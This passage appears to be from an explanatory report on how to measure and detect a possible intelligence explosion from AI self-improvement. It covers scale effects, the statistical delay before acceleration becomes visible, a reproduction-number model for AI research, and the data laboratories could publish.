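The choice of scale can change the shape of a growth curve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a chess program that gains 50 rating points every year. Its rating rises in a straight line, but every 400 points multiplies its odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so those odds grow exponentially, by 33 percent a year. Both descriptions are correct, and the Epoch index has the same ambiguity because a straight line on it corresponds to exponential growth in effective computing.

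Taking the logarithm of a quantity cannot hide a true blow-up, because if the quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. But some measures can become infinite when capability does not. Suppose a system makes a mistake every ten hours, then every hundred, and finally never. The average time between mistakes has become infinite, but reliability has only reached 100 percent. Similarly, an infinite METR horizon would mean that a model could perfectly do the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. The model might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas.

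Even an ideal measure of capability could not prove or rule out a blow-up from a limited stretch of data. Growth can accelerate for ever without becoming infinite, and a blow-up depends on the whole curve, including the part not yet measured. A loop that is too weak for an explosion today may also strengthen once AI can do a missing part of the research, and a strong one may weaken when experiments run short. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* still treats a measured loop strength above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and a value below 1 as some evidence against.

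### How late an explosion might become visible

Improvements arrive irregularly, so a run of early successes can look like acceleration and a run of late ones can hide it. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* measures this effect in a model where improvements arrive at random but become more frequent as software gets better. In its main example, λ − β is 0.39 and software initially improves at a pace equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. Without randomness, the blow-up comes after 16.7 months.

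The paper then describes a hypothetical observer who must distinguish this process from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5 percent chance of mistaking either one for the other.

| Gain from each improvement | Months to blow-up (5–95% range) | Improvements the observer must see | Average months until then | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
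| 100% | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If each improvement doubles efficiency, the observer needs nine of them. By then software is 512 times as efficient, and on average less than two months remain. Many small improvements give a much earlier warning, because their random delays tend to average out.

Real observers would probably need longer to detect acceleration than the imagined one, who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows both the starting pace and exactly how fast an explosion would accelerate. The authors estimate, without proof, that an observer who did not know the starting pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. People outside a laboratory see a few model releases a year, each of which combines many smaller changes, so insiders with a record of every efficiency gain could notice acceleration much sooner.

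It can also be hard to decide what counts as an improvement. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error.

Uncertainty about r spreads the possible dates further. The paper's example uses a range for r of roughly 0.7 to 2.1, which gives a 74 percent chance that r exceeds 1. When it does, the blow-up still takes more than five years in 15 percent of cases and more than ten in 7 percent. These figures follow from the chosen range and are not forecasts.

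### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists ask how many new infections each infection causes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to improvements in AI:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose better AI could make research 10 percent more productive, 60 percent of that benefit reaches the next system, and progress becomes 4 percent harder. R is then 6/4, or 1.5, and a small gain grows over successive rounds. If only 30 percent of the benefit reaches the next system, R is 0.75 and the gain shrinks toward zero.

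This is closely related to the test for the software loop. In the invented laboratory's equation, a is λ and σ is β, so R equals r if none of the benefit is lost. If r is 1.2 but 20 percent of each benefit is lost, R falls to 0.96. An AI that produces excellent research may therefore fail to start an explosion if people cannot check and use its results.

In Burtsev's basic model, extra staff and chips make progress faster without changing R, so fast progress alone does not show that R is above 1. The length of each round also limits the pace. At R = 1.5 with six-month rounds, a small gain can grow to at most 2.25 times its size in a year, however much research the laboratory does.

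Measuring laboratories one at a time could miss explosive growth that depends on ideas passing between them. Suppose two identical laboratories each have an internal R of 0.7, and ideas from each one add another 0.4 at the other. Neither could sustain the loop alone, but the pair could, because their combined R is 1.1.

Like the elasticity test, Burtsev's approach is hard to apply because nobody has measured its inputs. He chose the values in his scenarios to show different kinds of growth, and existing data can't be used to estimate a, χ and σ separately. The approach's advantage is that χ represents the losses between a research result and a better model separately, so a laboratory could track them.

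### What laboratories could publish

Besides basic figures on software efficiency, research spending and AI's share of technical advances, the requests from Cunningham and colleagues and the other studies point to more specific data. These would help to separate a one-off gain, a self-sustaining loop and the effect of more chips:

1. **Research output with older and newer models.** A laboratory could give randomly chosen teams models ten index points apart, with the same computing for experiments. If each point adds 9 percent, the team with the better model should achieve about 2.4 times as much, and at 15 percent about four times as much. Repeating the trial with later models would show whether the effect is growing.
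2. **Software efficiency at fixed amounts of training computing.** Quarterly figures at several sizes would separate new discoveries from older ones that become more useful as models grow.
3. **Computing that runs AI researchers.** Its yearly growth and its share of research spending would show how much of the progress came from running more AI, as distinct from better AI.
4. **The fate of AI-produced improvements.** The share that reaches the next model would give an estimate of χ.
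5. **Completion dates, including those of unreleased models.** These would show whether rounds are getting shorter.

Companies may refuse to publish details that would help competitors. But most of these figures are ratios, growth rates or dates, and a company could release them, or let an outside auditor confirm them, without describing its methods.
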